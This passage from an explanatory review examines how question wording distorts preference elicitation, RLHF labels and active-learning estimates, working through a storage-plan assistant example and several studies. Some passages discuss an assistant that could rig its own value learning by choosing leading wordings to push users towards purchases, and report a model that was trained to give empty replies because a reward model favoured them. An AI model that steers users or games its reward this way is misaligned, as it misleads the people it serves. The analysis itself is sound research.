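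Annotators' answers can also depend on what they know about the purpose of the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman, Ho and Kool, published in 2024 and 2025, in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some set aside their own judgement to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. If a form mentions training, people may therefore report how they think an AI system should behave rather than what they would choose themselves. Both kinds of answer can be useful, but a developer who combines them can't tell them apart without a record of which form each person saw.

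### Treating RLHF as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question affects the answers. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that developers should apply the standards of survey research to RLHF, because RLHF also collects, filters and combines people's judgements. They find that current practice falls short of these standards in several ways.

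One of the standards is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a developer might ask which response is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking each person again would not reveal the problem, because each could give the same answer every time. The 2025 paper *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, likewise found that annotators have considerable freedom to interpret the principles they are supposed to apply, and that their judgements often differ.

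Survey researchers also define the population whose views they want to measure. The answers of a few dozen contractors hired by a company may not represent the users of its chatbot, let alone the public. According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, RLHF also falls short in how developers combine answers and interpret the results. Majority voting, for example, can give a 51-to-49 split the same training label as a unanimous judgement.

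D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines which outputs a language model will produce or avoid. Developers tell raters in advance how to recognise good behaviour, then remove disagreements or merge them into a single answer. The result reflects the developers' rules as well as the raters' views.

This comparison also suggests a reply to the criticism that RLHF is a poor survey. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse certain requests may want raters to apply its policy, not to measure anyone's preferences. Instructions that steer the raters' answers then serve their purpose. The company can still mislead people if it describes the resulting labels as human preferences.

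Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave ten people such instructions, training them to prefer whichever path had more points so far. These people chose that path 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people without the training. They rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Another ten people, who learned to judge paths by the best possible final score, gave their rule an average rating of 6.3. Both groups followed their rule about equally often, so the labels alone would not show which rule people thought was right.

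D'Alonzo and colleagues closely read OpenAI's technical reports and product documents since 2017 and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values it represents. Companies may follow better procedures than they describe publicly. But without the exact questions and instructions, outsiders can't repeat the data collection with different wording to see whether the answers change.

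### Positive and negative prompts in reward models

Some developers have released their finished reward models, so outsiders can test them directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined ten of these models. They gave each model a short question and had it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a response. One question asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and another asked for the worst.

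The reward models did not treat the two questions as exact opposites, since reversing the ranking for one did not give the ranking for the other. Their scores distinguished more sharply between positive words, such as "good" and "wonderful", after the positive question, and between negative words after the negative question. Christian and colleagues compare this sensitivity to framing with human cognitive biases. It resembles Shafir's idea that people give more weight to good points when choosing and to bad points when rejecting.

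The resemblance does not show that the people who labelled the training data had this bias. The two questions have different correct answers, so a person with stable views could also think harder about good things when asked for the best and about bad things when asked for the worst. The test also used one-token responses, whereas raters usually compare much longer ones.

The asymmetry could also have arisen before anyone labelled the preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned, from a huge amount of text, how people write about good and bad things. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different kinds of values, even when trained on the same preference data with the same procedure. Those differences must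 have come from the underlying language models.

To find out whether raters contribute to the asymmetry, researchers could randomly assign them to positive or negative wordings of the same comparison, such as "Which response is better?" or "Which response is worse?" They could then train reward models on each set of labels, starting from the same language model. Any consistent difference between the reward models would have to come from the labels, as it did in the experiment by Kern and colleagues.

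## Why phrasing misleads a system that selects its questions

The storage assistant's choice model has no term for wording. Adding one shows how wording affects what the assistant learns:

P(private plan) = σ(β(θ − c) + b)

The new term b is the pull of the wording towards the private plan, in units of utility. It is negative if the wording favours the standard plan and zero if the wording has no effect. Suppose a user has a θ of 9 and a β of 1, and that b is 0 for "privacy adds 9 dollars" and 1 for "dropping privacy saves 9 dollars". We can infer only the difference in b between the two wordings from users' choices, so treating the first as neutral is an assumption. A difference of 1 is plausible, since the average gap between gain and loss wording in the 1999 analysis corresponds to about 0.9. All figures for the storage example below are calculated from this formula, not measured in real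 users.

### Wording matters most on close calls

The same pull has very different effects at different prices.

| Extra price c | Chance of choosing private, b = 0 | Chance of choosing private, b = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 point |
| 7 dollars | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 9 dollars | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 10 dollars | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 13 dollars | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

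At 5 dollars, the private plan is such a good deal for this user that the wording hardly matters. At 9 dollars the user is indifferent, and the wording shifts the odds from even to almost three to one.

A small change in b changes the chance p of a yes in proportion to p(1 − p). The optimal-design formula for the information in an answer contains the same factor, so wording has the most influence at the prices that reveal most about θ. At those prices the user is nearly undecided and responds to anything that favours one side.

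An assistant that actively selects its questions tends to ask about these prices. If it drew prices at random between 0 and 16 dollars, the wording would raise the chance of a yes by 6 percentage points on average. At the price where an active assistant ends up, the wording raises it by 23 points. A developer who tested the wording on random questions would therefore see about a quarter of its effect in use.

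### A precise estimate of the wrong value

The formula can be rearranged to show what an assistant that ignores b will learn:

β(θ − c) + b = β((θ + b/β) − c)

If β is 1, a user with a θ of 9 and a b of 1 answers every question like a user with a θ of 10 and no wording effect. The assistant therefore converges on θ + b/β, which is 10 dollars. At 9 dollars the user accepts 73% of the time, so the assistant tries higher prices. At 10 dollars the user accepts half the time, and the assistant takes this as the point of indifference. The same wording effect causes a larger error when the user is more erratic. The error is 2 dollars if β is 0.5 and 33 cents if β is 3.

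Each answer near 10 dollars provides 0.25 units of information. After 100 answers, the standard error (the typical random error in the estimate) is 1/√(100 × 0.25), or 0.2 dollars. The assistant's 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.60 to 10.40 dollars, and the true value is five standard errors from its centre. For any β, the error after n well-placed answers is b√n/2 standard errors. When b is 1, the interval already misses θ about half the time after 16 answers.

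Random questioning leads to the same 10 dollars, but it takes about four times as many answers to become equally sure of it.

| Answers | Standard error, active | Standard error, random | Interval includes 9 dollars, active | Interval includes 9 dollars, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 cents | 80 cents | 29% of the time | 76% of the time |
| 100 | 20 cents | 40 cents | 0.1% | 30% |
| 400 | 10 cents | 20 cents | almost never | 0.1% |

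In this model, active selection does not create the error. Its estimate is slightly closer to the truth than that of random questioning, with a typical total error of 1.08 dollars after 25 answers compared with 1.28. But active selection shrinks the assistant's margin of error much faster than its actual error. Suppose that after 100 selected questions, the private plan is offered for an extra 9.50 dollars. The assistant would be over 99% sure that the user wants it and might buy it without asking, although the user values privacy at only 9 dollars.

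Checking the assistant's predictions against new answers would not expose the mistake if the new questions used the same wording, because the assistant would predict those answers correctly. Adding b to the model as an unknown helps only in part. With one wording, no choice of prices can separate b from θ, since the answers depend on them only through the sum θ + b/β. If the assistant started out expecting b to be zero, with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error for θ after 100 answers would be about 1.02 dollars instead of 0.20. The larger figure would reflect the real uncertainty about θ, but no number of further answers in that wording would bring it below 1 dollar.

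### When the pull changes with the price

Active and random questioning reach the same wrong value only because b is the same at every price. With a constant b, the user answers like someone with a different value, whom the assistant's model can still describe. If b varies, the model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its unknowns reproduces how people answer. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learning uses its model both to interpret answers and to choose questions, so a misspecified model can do harm at both steps.

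Suppose the wording affects the user's answer only when the choice is close, so that b is 1 for prices within 2 dollars of θ and 0 otherwise. An active assistant still converges on 10 dollars, because all its later questions fall within that range. An assistant that asks random questions converges on about 9.74 dollars, because many of its questions fall outside the range.

Random questioning does worse under a different pattern of wording effects. Suppose that 20% of the time the user ignores the price and takes whichever plan the wording favours, and otherwise answers according to the logistic model. Active questioning then converges on about 9.51 dollars and random questioning on about 10.40. The random questions include many high prices that the user would normally refuse, and the assistant misreads each careless yes at 14 or 15 dollars as strong evidence for a high θ. Whether selection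 enlarges or reduces a wording error therefore depends on the prices at which the wording changes the user's answers, which a designer rarely knows.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied a related kind of misspecification and found that selecting questions could make predictions worse. They simulated people who accepted or rejected gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner chose from 200 gambles and assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights each outcome's utility by its actual probability. When the simulated people did follow it, active and random questioning ended up equally accurate, but active questioning reached that accuracy sooner. When they followed a version of prospect theory that the learner's model could not imitate,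 active questioning gave systematically worse predictions over the 200 gambles than random questioning. The gap shrank when the learner assumed that people's choices were noisier than they were. The simulations didn't vary the wording of questions, so the result concerns misspecified models in general. It applies to phrasing only so far as a wording effect changes the shape of the answers and not just their centre.

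Tang and colleagues analyse such errors by splitting a model's prediction error into three parts. The first is the gap between the truth and the best version of the model, and the second is the gap between that version and the one the system has learned. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction and add up, or point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The analysis assumes that a given question produces the same spread of answers during learning and in later use. This assumption fails if a user reads one wording in the questionnaire and another when buying a plan. With a constant b and unlimited answers, all three parts would be zero for questions in the original wording, but the estimate of θ would still be a dollar too high.

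### How wording leaks into the weights of features

Most systems learn several weights at once, such as how much a user would pay for privacy, speed and a lower risk of losing files. How a wording effect changes these weights depends on what the effect is attached to.

A constant bias towards the first option does little damage if the system shuffles the positions. Suppose the bias is worth 1 unit and one plan is better by 2 units. The user picks the better plan 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, an average of 84%, compared with 88% without the bias. From that average, the system would estimate a lead of about 1.67 units instead of 2. When two plans are tied, the user picks each one 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, which averages to 50%, so the plans still appear tied. Shuffling thus turns the bias into something like extra random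 error, which makes the user look less consistent but doesn't favour any feature.

Shuffling the plans' positions can't remove a bias that is tied to a feature. Suppose the user would pay 2 dollars a month to lower the chance of losing files by one percentage point. The assistant always states this risk as a loss ("a 3% chance of losing your files") and never as a gain ("a 97% chance of keeping them"). If the loss wording doubles the weight the user gives to the risk, the assistant will learn a weight of 4 dollars. The wording stays with the feature wherever the plan appears on the page, so every answer supports the inflated figure. The error also distorts comparisons with weights that the assistant has learned correctly. This user values privacy at 9 dollars, as much as a 4.5-point reduction in the risk of losing files, but the assistant would give up privacy for a 2.25-point reduction.

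The original storage example already works this way, since θ is the weight on privacy and the wording always favours the private plan.

Statisticians call an unknown such as b, which affects the answers but is of no interest in itself, a nuisance parameter. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, describe how it contaminates the estimate, using a linear model:

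y = θx₁ + ψx₂ + random error

Here y is the outcome, x₁ and x₂ are features of the question, θ is the quantity of interest and ψ (psi) is the nuisance. A learner that expects ψ to be small when it is large will attribute the large outcomes to θ. Sloman and colleagues prove that in this model there is no limit to how badly an answer can mislead the learner, because ψ can be arbitrarily far from what the learner expects.

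They also simulated a choice model close to the one in the storage example, P(yes) = σ(θ − ψx), where ψ might stand for how accurately a person takes in the options. They drew 10,000 pairs of θ and ψ from the learner's own starting beliefs and, for each pair, considered the question that seemed most informative about θ. In 25% of cases, the answer would on average move the learner's beliefs away from the true θ. This happened even though the learner's formula had the right form and included ψ. The storage assistant starts with a worse formula, because it leaves out b.

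Choosing questions by expected information gain does not automatically solve this problem. The total information in an answer is what it reveals about θ plus what it would reveal about ψ if the learner already knew θ. A system that scores questions only on θ can keep choosing ones that reveal nothing about ψ. Sloman and colleagues show that the interference can then grow as answers accumulate. This can happen to the storage assistant as long as it selects only prices.

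### How early answers steer later questions

Wording can also become linked to a feature without any designer intending it, if earlier answers affect how the system presents later questions. Suppose a user cares equally about privacy and speed. The assistant repeatedly offers a private plan and a fast plan at the same price, and the plan on the left has a pull of 1. To be helpful, the assistant puts the plan the user has chosen more often on the left, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal.

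The user is equally likely to choose either plan in the first question. If they choose the private plan, the assistant shows it on the left next time, and the user has a 73% chance of choosing it again. As long as the private plan stays ahead, the left-hand position favours it, and the assistant gradually concludes that privacy is worth 1 unit more than speed. If speed gets ahead early, the assistant concludes the reverse. By this calculation, the first answer determines the final conclusion about 82% of the time. Two users with identical values can end up with opposite profiles, and each profile will look well supported. Shuffling the plans' positions would prevent this.

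Early answers also affect later questions when the presentation is fixed, because the system uses them to decide what to ask. Market researchers have argued about the consequences for conjoint analysis, a method of estimating how much each feature adds to a product's value. Some of their questionnaires pick pairs of products that the current estimates predict to be nearly tied. Those estimates contain the random errors of earlier answers, so the errors help to determine the next question. In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) argue that choosing pairs this way biases the results, making minor features look too valuable relative to major ones.

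*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* re-examines this claim and defends analysing such data through the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded answers under each candidate set of utilities. The likelihood contains all the information in the data about the utilities, so an analysis based on it can ignore how the system chose its questions. Bayes' rule uses the data only through the likelihood, so the storage assistant's update needs no correction even though earlier answers determined the price.

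But this defence requires a likelihood that describes how people answer. An assistant whose model has no term for wording calculates the wrong probabilities, and the likelihood principle does not correct them. In the left-hand plan example, a model that included the effect of position would recover from a bad start, because it would expect 73% of answers to favour that plan even if the user had no preference. Without that term, the assistant treats the effects of its own layout as evidence about the user.

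According to Keswani and colleagues, active learning for moral preferences assumes, among other things, that the order of questions doesn't affect people's answers. They also simulated people whose preferences changed completely after the first few comparisons. When there were many features to learn, both active methods they tested did no better than random questioning, or did worse, because they still chose questions based on the outdated answers. An early answer that reflects the question's wording could similarly affect which questions are chosen later, though the simulations didn't test this.

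### When the system also picks the wording

A system that chooses among several wordings can also go wrong in another way, depending on what information it has about b.

If the assistant knows b exactly for every wording, choosing the wording is harmless and occasionally useful. Suppose the assistant can ask only about a price of 5 dollars, which the user with a θ of 9 accepts 98% of the time. A wording with a b of −4 would lower the chance to 50% and make the answer about 14 times as informative. The assistant could then correct its estimate for the wording's known effect. But it needs an accurate value for b, because with a β of 1, an error of 1 in b causes an error of 1 dollar in the estimate of θ.

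The danger comes from rules that reward predictable answers. A designer might reasonably adopt such a rule because people who contradict themselves seem not to have understood the question. The table below shows how increasingly leading wordings would perform at 9 dollars, where the user is indifferent.

| Pull of the wording b | Chance of choosing private | Same answer when asked twice | Information about θ |
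|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 units |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.20 units |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.10 units |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.05 units |

A developer who chose among these wordings by how often people give the same answer when asked again would pick the most leading one, even though it reveals the least about the user. A system that tries to maximise the share of answers it predicts correctly would make the same choice.

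Expected information gain penalises uninformative questions, but to compute it the system must estimate how unpredictable the answers would be if it knew θ. If it bases that estimate on how consistently people answer each wording, and treats consistency as a sign of a high β, it will mistake a leading wording for a clear one.

Wording that leans towards the answer the system already predicts is especially hard to detect. An assistant might ask, "You seem to value privacy at about 10 dollars, so would you pay 9?" Suppose such a lead-in adds a pull of 1 towards yes at prices below the assistant's estimate and towards no at prices above it. If the estimate is 9 dollars, the user gives the unexpected answer at 8 or 10 dollars 12% of the time instead of 27%. These answers look like those of a user with a β of 2, so a system that favours consistent answers will choose the leading question over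 a plain one.

The lead-in also makes wrong estimates look right. If the assistant's estimate is 9.80 dollars, the user has a 62% chance of accepting a price of 9.50 but only an 11% chance of accepting 10.10. These answers seem to confirm an estimate of about 9.80. By the same calculation, the user's answers would seem to confirm any estimate between 8 and 10 dollars, so where the assistant ends up within that range depends on its early questions. A language model that writes each question from the conversation so far could produce lead-ins like this without anyone asking for them.

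Some researchers choose wordings to suit the learner, as in the driving game described earlier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this could be worthwhile even with a perfect description of how people form preferences, because a system might learn from fewer answers if people answered in a different way. The utilities in their game were known and could serve as a check, but the storage assistant's designer doesn't know the users' utilities. If a new wording makes the answers fit the logistic curve better, the designer can't tell whether it has helped users express what they value or led them to answers that don't reflect it.

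The formal work closest to this problem is on systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. In the example, being a banker is easier to succeed at and earns a reward of 10, while being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", they in effect pick the career by choosing which parent to ask.

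Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's own actions can change what it should expect to learn. They call a process uninfluenceable if what the system learns depends only on facts about the world outside its control. They prove that an uninfluenceable process can't be riggable. The storage assistant without a wording term is riggable because it will learn 9 dollars if it uses one wording and 10 if it uses the other. If its model included the correct b for each wording, it would learn 9 dollars either way.

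In another version of the example, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can no longer steer the result in a chosen direction, but the career still depends on which parent the child asks. Similarly, an assistant that picks its wording arbitrarily, without knowing how the wording biases the answer, can't steer what it learns, but what it learns still depends on the wording it picks.

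A system also needs a reason to exploit a riggable process. An assistant that selects questions only for their information gains nothing from a higher θ. If it also earned a commission on private plans, or if its developers trained it to complete more sales, it would gain by using the wording that leads users to accept. Armstrong and colleagues show that a system with a riggable process may even choose actions that are certain to lower its reward under every goal it is considering, because those actions push it towards learning a goal that is easier to satisfy.

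## Whether selected questions still beat random ones

When errors follow the logistic model and β is 1, the storage assistant needs about a quarter as many answers with active selection as with random questioning. A wording effect can shift the estimate without changing that advantage, or it can change which method has the larger error. Tests of active selection have had mixed results. Most use simulated people, whose preferences the researchers know, or AI judges, which are cheap to query.

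### Simulated people who err or change

Keswani and colleagues tested two active methods on simulated people who compared pairs of cases. Each case had 3 to 15 features, scored from 1 to 10, and each person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature. After 5 to 50 questions, they checked how well each method predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people per setting.

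Before each question, the two active methods drew 1,000 random comparisons and chose one. The first chose the comparison closest to a tie under the current estimate, much like uncertainty sampling. The second, Bayesian selection, chose the one with the highest expected information gain. Random questioning and both active methods estimated the weights from the answers in the same way, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions. When people had stable weights and made no errors, both active methods beat random questioning in every case.

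Bayesian selection kept its lead over random questions when the researchers added random error to the difference in utility, even when the error was large. With a standard deviation of 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The near-tie method lost its lead as the errors grew. This is consistent with how the two methods choose questions, since only Bayesian selection, which uses expected information gain, allows for the person's own errors.

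In some simulations, each person's weights varied randomly around a fixed centre from one comparison to the next. Both active methods then lost their lead and did about as well as random questioning at almost every noise level.

Part of the explanation is that the second kind of noise, which varies the weights, was larger. Keswani and colleagues describe both kinds by a number σ, but the same σ produces different amounts of error. Two random cases typically differ by about 4 points on each feature, so varying the weights with a σ of 2 moves the difference in utility by about 8 units, while adding error to the utility with a σ of 2 moves it by only 2. With ten features, the typical difference in utility is about 7 units, so varying the weights can easily reverse a choice.

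Varying weights also make it less useful to pick options that are far apart. Suppose a user values one point of privacy and one point of speed at 1 unit each. One plan has 1.5 points more privacy and the other has 1 point more speed, so the private plan leads by 0.5 units. If each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.54, and the user picks the better plan 82% of the time. Making both differences ten times larger raises the lead to 5 units and its standard deviation to 5.4, so the user's accuracy stays at 82%. If the error were instead added after the weighing, with its standard deviation fixed at 0.54, the user would almost never get the larger comparison wrong.

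### When preferences change partway through

In other simulations, people changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some kept only their most important feature, some kept one at random, some went from one feature to all, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, Bayesian selection recovered well. It overtook random questioning within about 10 comparisons after an early switch to the single most important feature, but took up to 20 after a complete change of weights.

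When there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes reduced their performance less. When people kept their four most important features instead of one, both methods regained their lead.

In the storage example, selecting questions can slow the recovery. Suppose the assistant has 30 answers from a user whose θ is 9, and θ then falls to 5. The assistant asks 20 more questions and gives old and new answers equal weight. If it drew all its prices at random, its final estimate would be about 7.40 dollars, the average of 9 and 5 weighted by the number of answers. If it always asked at its current estimate, its final estimate would be about 8 dollars, because the 30 answers near 9 dollars strongly support the old value and the later refusals,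 at prices between 8 and 9 dollars, show only that θ is now lower.

Active selection would eventually recover, but designers use it because they can ask only a few questions, so they may run out of questions before it recovers.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who did not decide by adding up weighted features, although the learning system assumed they did. Some followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 without caring about the exact age. With many features, Bayesian selection was slightly more accurate than random questioning after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods were about as accurate as random questioning, or less accurate.

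Other people gave a feature more or less weight depending on another feature, for example caring more about a patient's dependants if the patient was young. Active selection still outperformed random selection only when such interactions were few relative to the number of features. Its advantage also shrank when people used information the system didn't have. In all these cases, a comparison the system predicts will be a near-tie may be an easy decision for the person, so the answer provides less information than predicted.

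A framing effect can resemble any of these problems, depending on how the wording varies.

| Wording in the questionnaire | What the user's answers resemble | Likely effect on active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same, with a constant pull | Stable but different preferences | Keeps its lead, but learns the wrong value |
| Varies at random and adds a constant pull towards one plan | Random error in the answer | Bayesian selection keeps its lead |
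| Varies at random and changes the weight of a feature | Weights that vary between questions | Loses most or all of its lead |
| Changes permanently partway through | A change of preferences | May fall behind if the change is late and there are many features |
| Has a pull that depends on the options | A wrong model | Loses more of its lead as the model gets worse |

Keswani and colleagues didn't simulate wording, but this comparison suggests by analogy that varying the wording at random can sometimes do harm. If the assistant alternates between "a 3% chance of losing your files" and "a 97% chance of keeping them", and the first doubles the weight the user gives this risk, that weight will jump between two values. The estimate will settle somewhere between them, and the assistant may need more questions to get there.

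### Selected comparisons in language-model training

The most extensive negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using an online version of DPO. In this method, the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model learns from these comparisons before writing more. The judges were three reward models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and no people took part.

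The active method first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable. It then picked the pairs of responses to those prompts that were furthest apart in quality by the model's current estimate. The comparison method picked pairs at random. Both methods used the same number of labels.

The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before this training. They also measured how the trained model's average accuracy changed on seven standard tests of general ability. Results differed widely between settings, as these four examples show.

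| Model, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, following instructions, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

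Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection was ahead in the other 10. Each average comes from only three training runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Oh and colleagues see the clearest benefit of active selection in preventing collapses, in which a model loses much of its general ability. In the first row of the table, for example, the spread between runs suggests that one of the three random runs lost nearly 30 points while the others barely changed. But active selection did not reliably prevent collapses. Average losses exceeded 9 points in three of the 27 combinations with active selection, compared with six with random selection.

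The collapses also show why a judge's approval is a poor measure of success. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing while its win rate rose above 70%, because the Beaver reward model scored empty responses higher and Gemma-2B was trained to produce them. More informative comparisons would not have corrected the judge's bias, since its answers would all have reflected that bias.

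Each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. These times include generating the responses and training on them, as well as choosing the pairs. The extra 172 seconds matter a great deal when an AI judge supplies the labels, but they would matter less with human annotators. At 56 seconds per judgement, one person would complete only three judgements in that time.

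### Why other studies found a benefit

Zhao and Jun got better results from the method described earlier, which asks about pairs of responses where people's preference is still unclear. They tested it on stored human judgements from a dataset of helpful and harmless responses from the AI company Anthropic. To keep the comparison simple, they used a fixed language model to turn each response into a list of numbers and learned only how much weight to give each number. Each method requested labels in batches of 50, and Zhao and Jun repeated the test with 50 random divisions of the data.

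Their method predicted new human judgements more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up.

They then used the learned reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and on average those made with Zhao and Jun's method scored higher than those made with any of the five alternatives. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so the advantage is less certain in those comparisons.

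Cercola and colleagues also found that selecting questions helped, using a language model with only 70 million parameters and another model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained on random pairs predicted the annotator's preferences with 56.1% accuracy. The five versions of their method for selecting pairs reached 57.7 to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the best version reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

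The second result is less reliable than the size of the gap suggests, because it comes from a single run and the best version is just the one that scored highest of the five. Accuracy with random pairs was also lower than in the smaller experiment, despite 2.5 times as much training data. The reported improvement is 14%, but the accuracy figures imply about 16%.

These studies conflict less directly with Oh and colleagues' negative result than it may seem. Oh and colleagues' active method selected pairs that were far apart in quality, whereas Zhao and Jun's selects pairs whose order is uncertain. Under the logistic model, pairs far apart in quality provide much less information than near-ties that differ just as much in their features. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against expected information gain or Zhao and Jun's rule.

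The studies also measured different things. The positive results mainly concern the accuracy of a reward model, while Oh and colleagues measured the finished language model. A more accurate reward model may make little difference if the language model needs only a small adjustment. Oh and colleagues suggest this is true of modern language models because they have already learned a great deal before this training. They also suggest that random pairs of a model's own responses provide enough variety. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no models above 7 billion parameters.

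None of these experiments shows how selected questions affect the people who answer them. Zhao and Jun used human judgements, but people had made them before any method selected the pairs, so the label for a pair was the same whichever method requested it. In live use, a method that favours difficult pairs could tire people or make them more sensitive to wording, and stored labels can't show either effect.

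### When a language model writes the questions

In the systems described so far, researchers can change the selection rule without changing the wording. This is harder when a language model writes the questions, because a new question usually comes with new wording.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* introduced one such method, GATE, and tested it with people on content recommendation, moral reasoning and rules for valid email addresses. The answers to its questions were often more informative than instructions users wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and users reported that GATE took less effort. These results show that the whole process can work well, but they don't separate the benefit of asking about the right thing from the benefit of asking about it clearly.

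OPEN, the system that Handa and colleagues tested on news preferences, is easier to analyse because it separates the choice of a question from its wording. In their user studies, it did better than a language model choosing questions by itself and better than statistical selection that presented questions as bare lists of features. The second comparison shows that good selection helps less when people struggle to read the questions. Because it compares readable questions with ones that people found confusing, it doesn't show what happens when two equally clear wordings favour different answers.

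A small change in design would separate the effect of selecting questions from the effect of wording them. A language model could write a set of questions in advance, as in APRICOT, and the system could then pick from that set either by expected information gain or at random. Both versions would draw from the same set, so a difference in accuracy would be due to selection. To measure the effect of wording, the language model would also have to write each question in two ways that mean the same thing.

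### Simulated users that react to wording

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers often test these systems on a language model instructed to answer as a particular user would. They can give this simulated user a known set of preferences and check whether the system recovers them, which is impossible with a real person. But the wording of a question may also affect the simulated user's answers.

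In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly phrasing affects language models' answers to questions with correct answers. Experts in law, finance, medicine and robotics prepared 756 situations, which the researchers turned into 54,756 questions. In one situation, someone wanted to sue a national chain after its local shop had closed. The model might be asked "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other questions named a wrong category or added a reason for choosing one.

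The researchers tested nine openly available models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, the models were right 55–62% of the time. When the question named the correct option, accuracy rose to 70–90%. When it named a wrong one, accuracy was 48–62%, below the neutral score for all but two models.

Average accuracy doesn't show how inconsistent the models were. They answered 52 to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version correctly for even one situation. This standard is very strict, because each situation had about 60 yes-or-no versions. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 60 correctly in only about 55% of situations.

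Some of the questions were also poor tests of equivalent wording. A model asked to confirm that something is not a courts question could reasonably agree by saying either "yes, correct" or "no, it isn't". Adding a reason can also change what a question asks. In the example above, the right answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes, but the researchers count no as right if the question adds "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently".

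The multiple-choice questions without an added reason, 12 for each situation, avoid both problems. The models averaged 43 to 63% accuracy on them but answered all 12 correctly in only 5 to 46% of situations. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. Kim and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering and did not test the leading commercial models on these questions, so the figures may overstate the problem for newer simulated users.

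Most of the models were also more accurate when the correct answer was yes than when it was no. This resembles acquiescence in human surveys, and it could distort a comparison between active and random questioning. As in the earlier calculation, if a simulated user says yes to 20% of questions regardless of the price, random questioning overestimates θ by more than active questioning does. A researcher would conclude that active selection is much more accurate, although much of its advantage would come from the simulated user's bias toward yes.

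If the wording affected the simulated user only when two options were almost equally good to that user, random questioning would instead end up closer to the true θ. A test on simulated users can therefore favour the wrong selection rule for real people, unless the simulated users react to wording as people do. Kim and colleagues tested factual questions and did not ask models to play users with particular values, so it is still unclear how strongly simulated users react to wording. Researchers could measure this by giving the same simulated user each question in both wordings.

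### Testing selection and wording together

Human studies have so far examined question selection and wording separately. Bıyık and colleagues had people answer questions from two selection rules but didn't vary the wording. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a form but didn't use active selection. Handa and colleagues changed both how their system chose questions and how it presented them, but didn't test every combination. None of these experiments shows whether active selection makes people's answers more or less dependent on wording. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues were still calling for studies in which people answer both selected and random questions about moral choices, even with the wording unchanged.

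An experiment on the storage example would need both selection rules and both wordings. Each person could answer one set of questions in a neutral wording and another in a wording that favours privacy, in random order, with half the people getting selected prices and half getting random ones. The researchers would then compare how far the change of wording moved the estimate in each half. The calculations in the previous section predict these shifts for a user with a β of 1:

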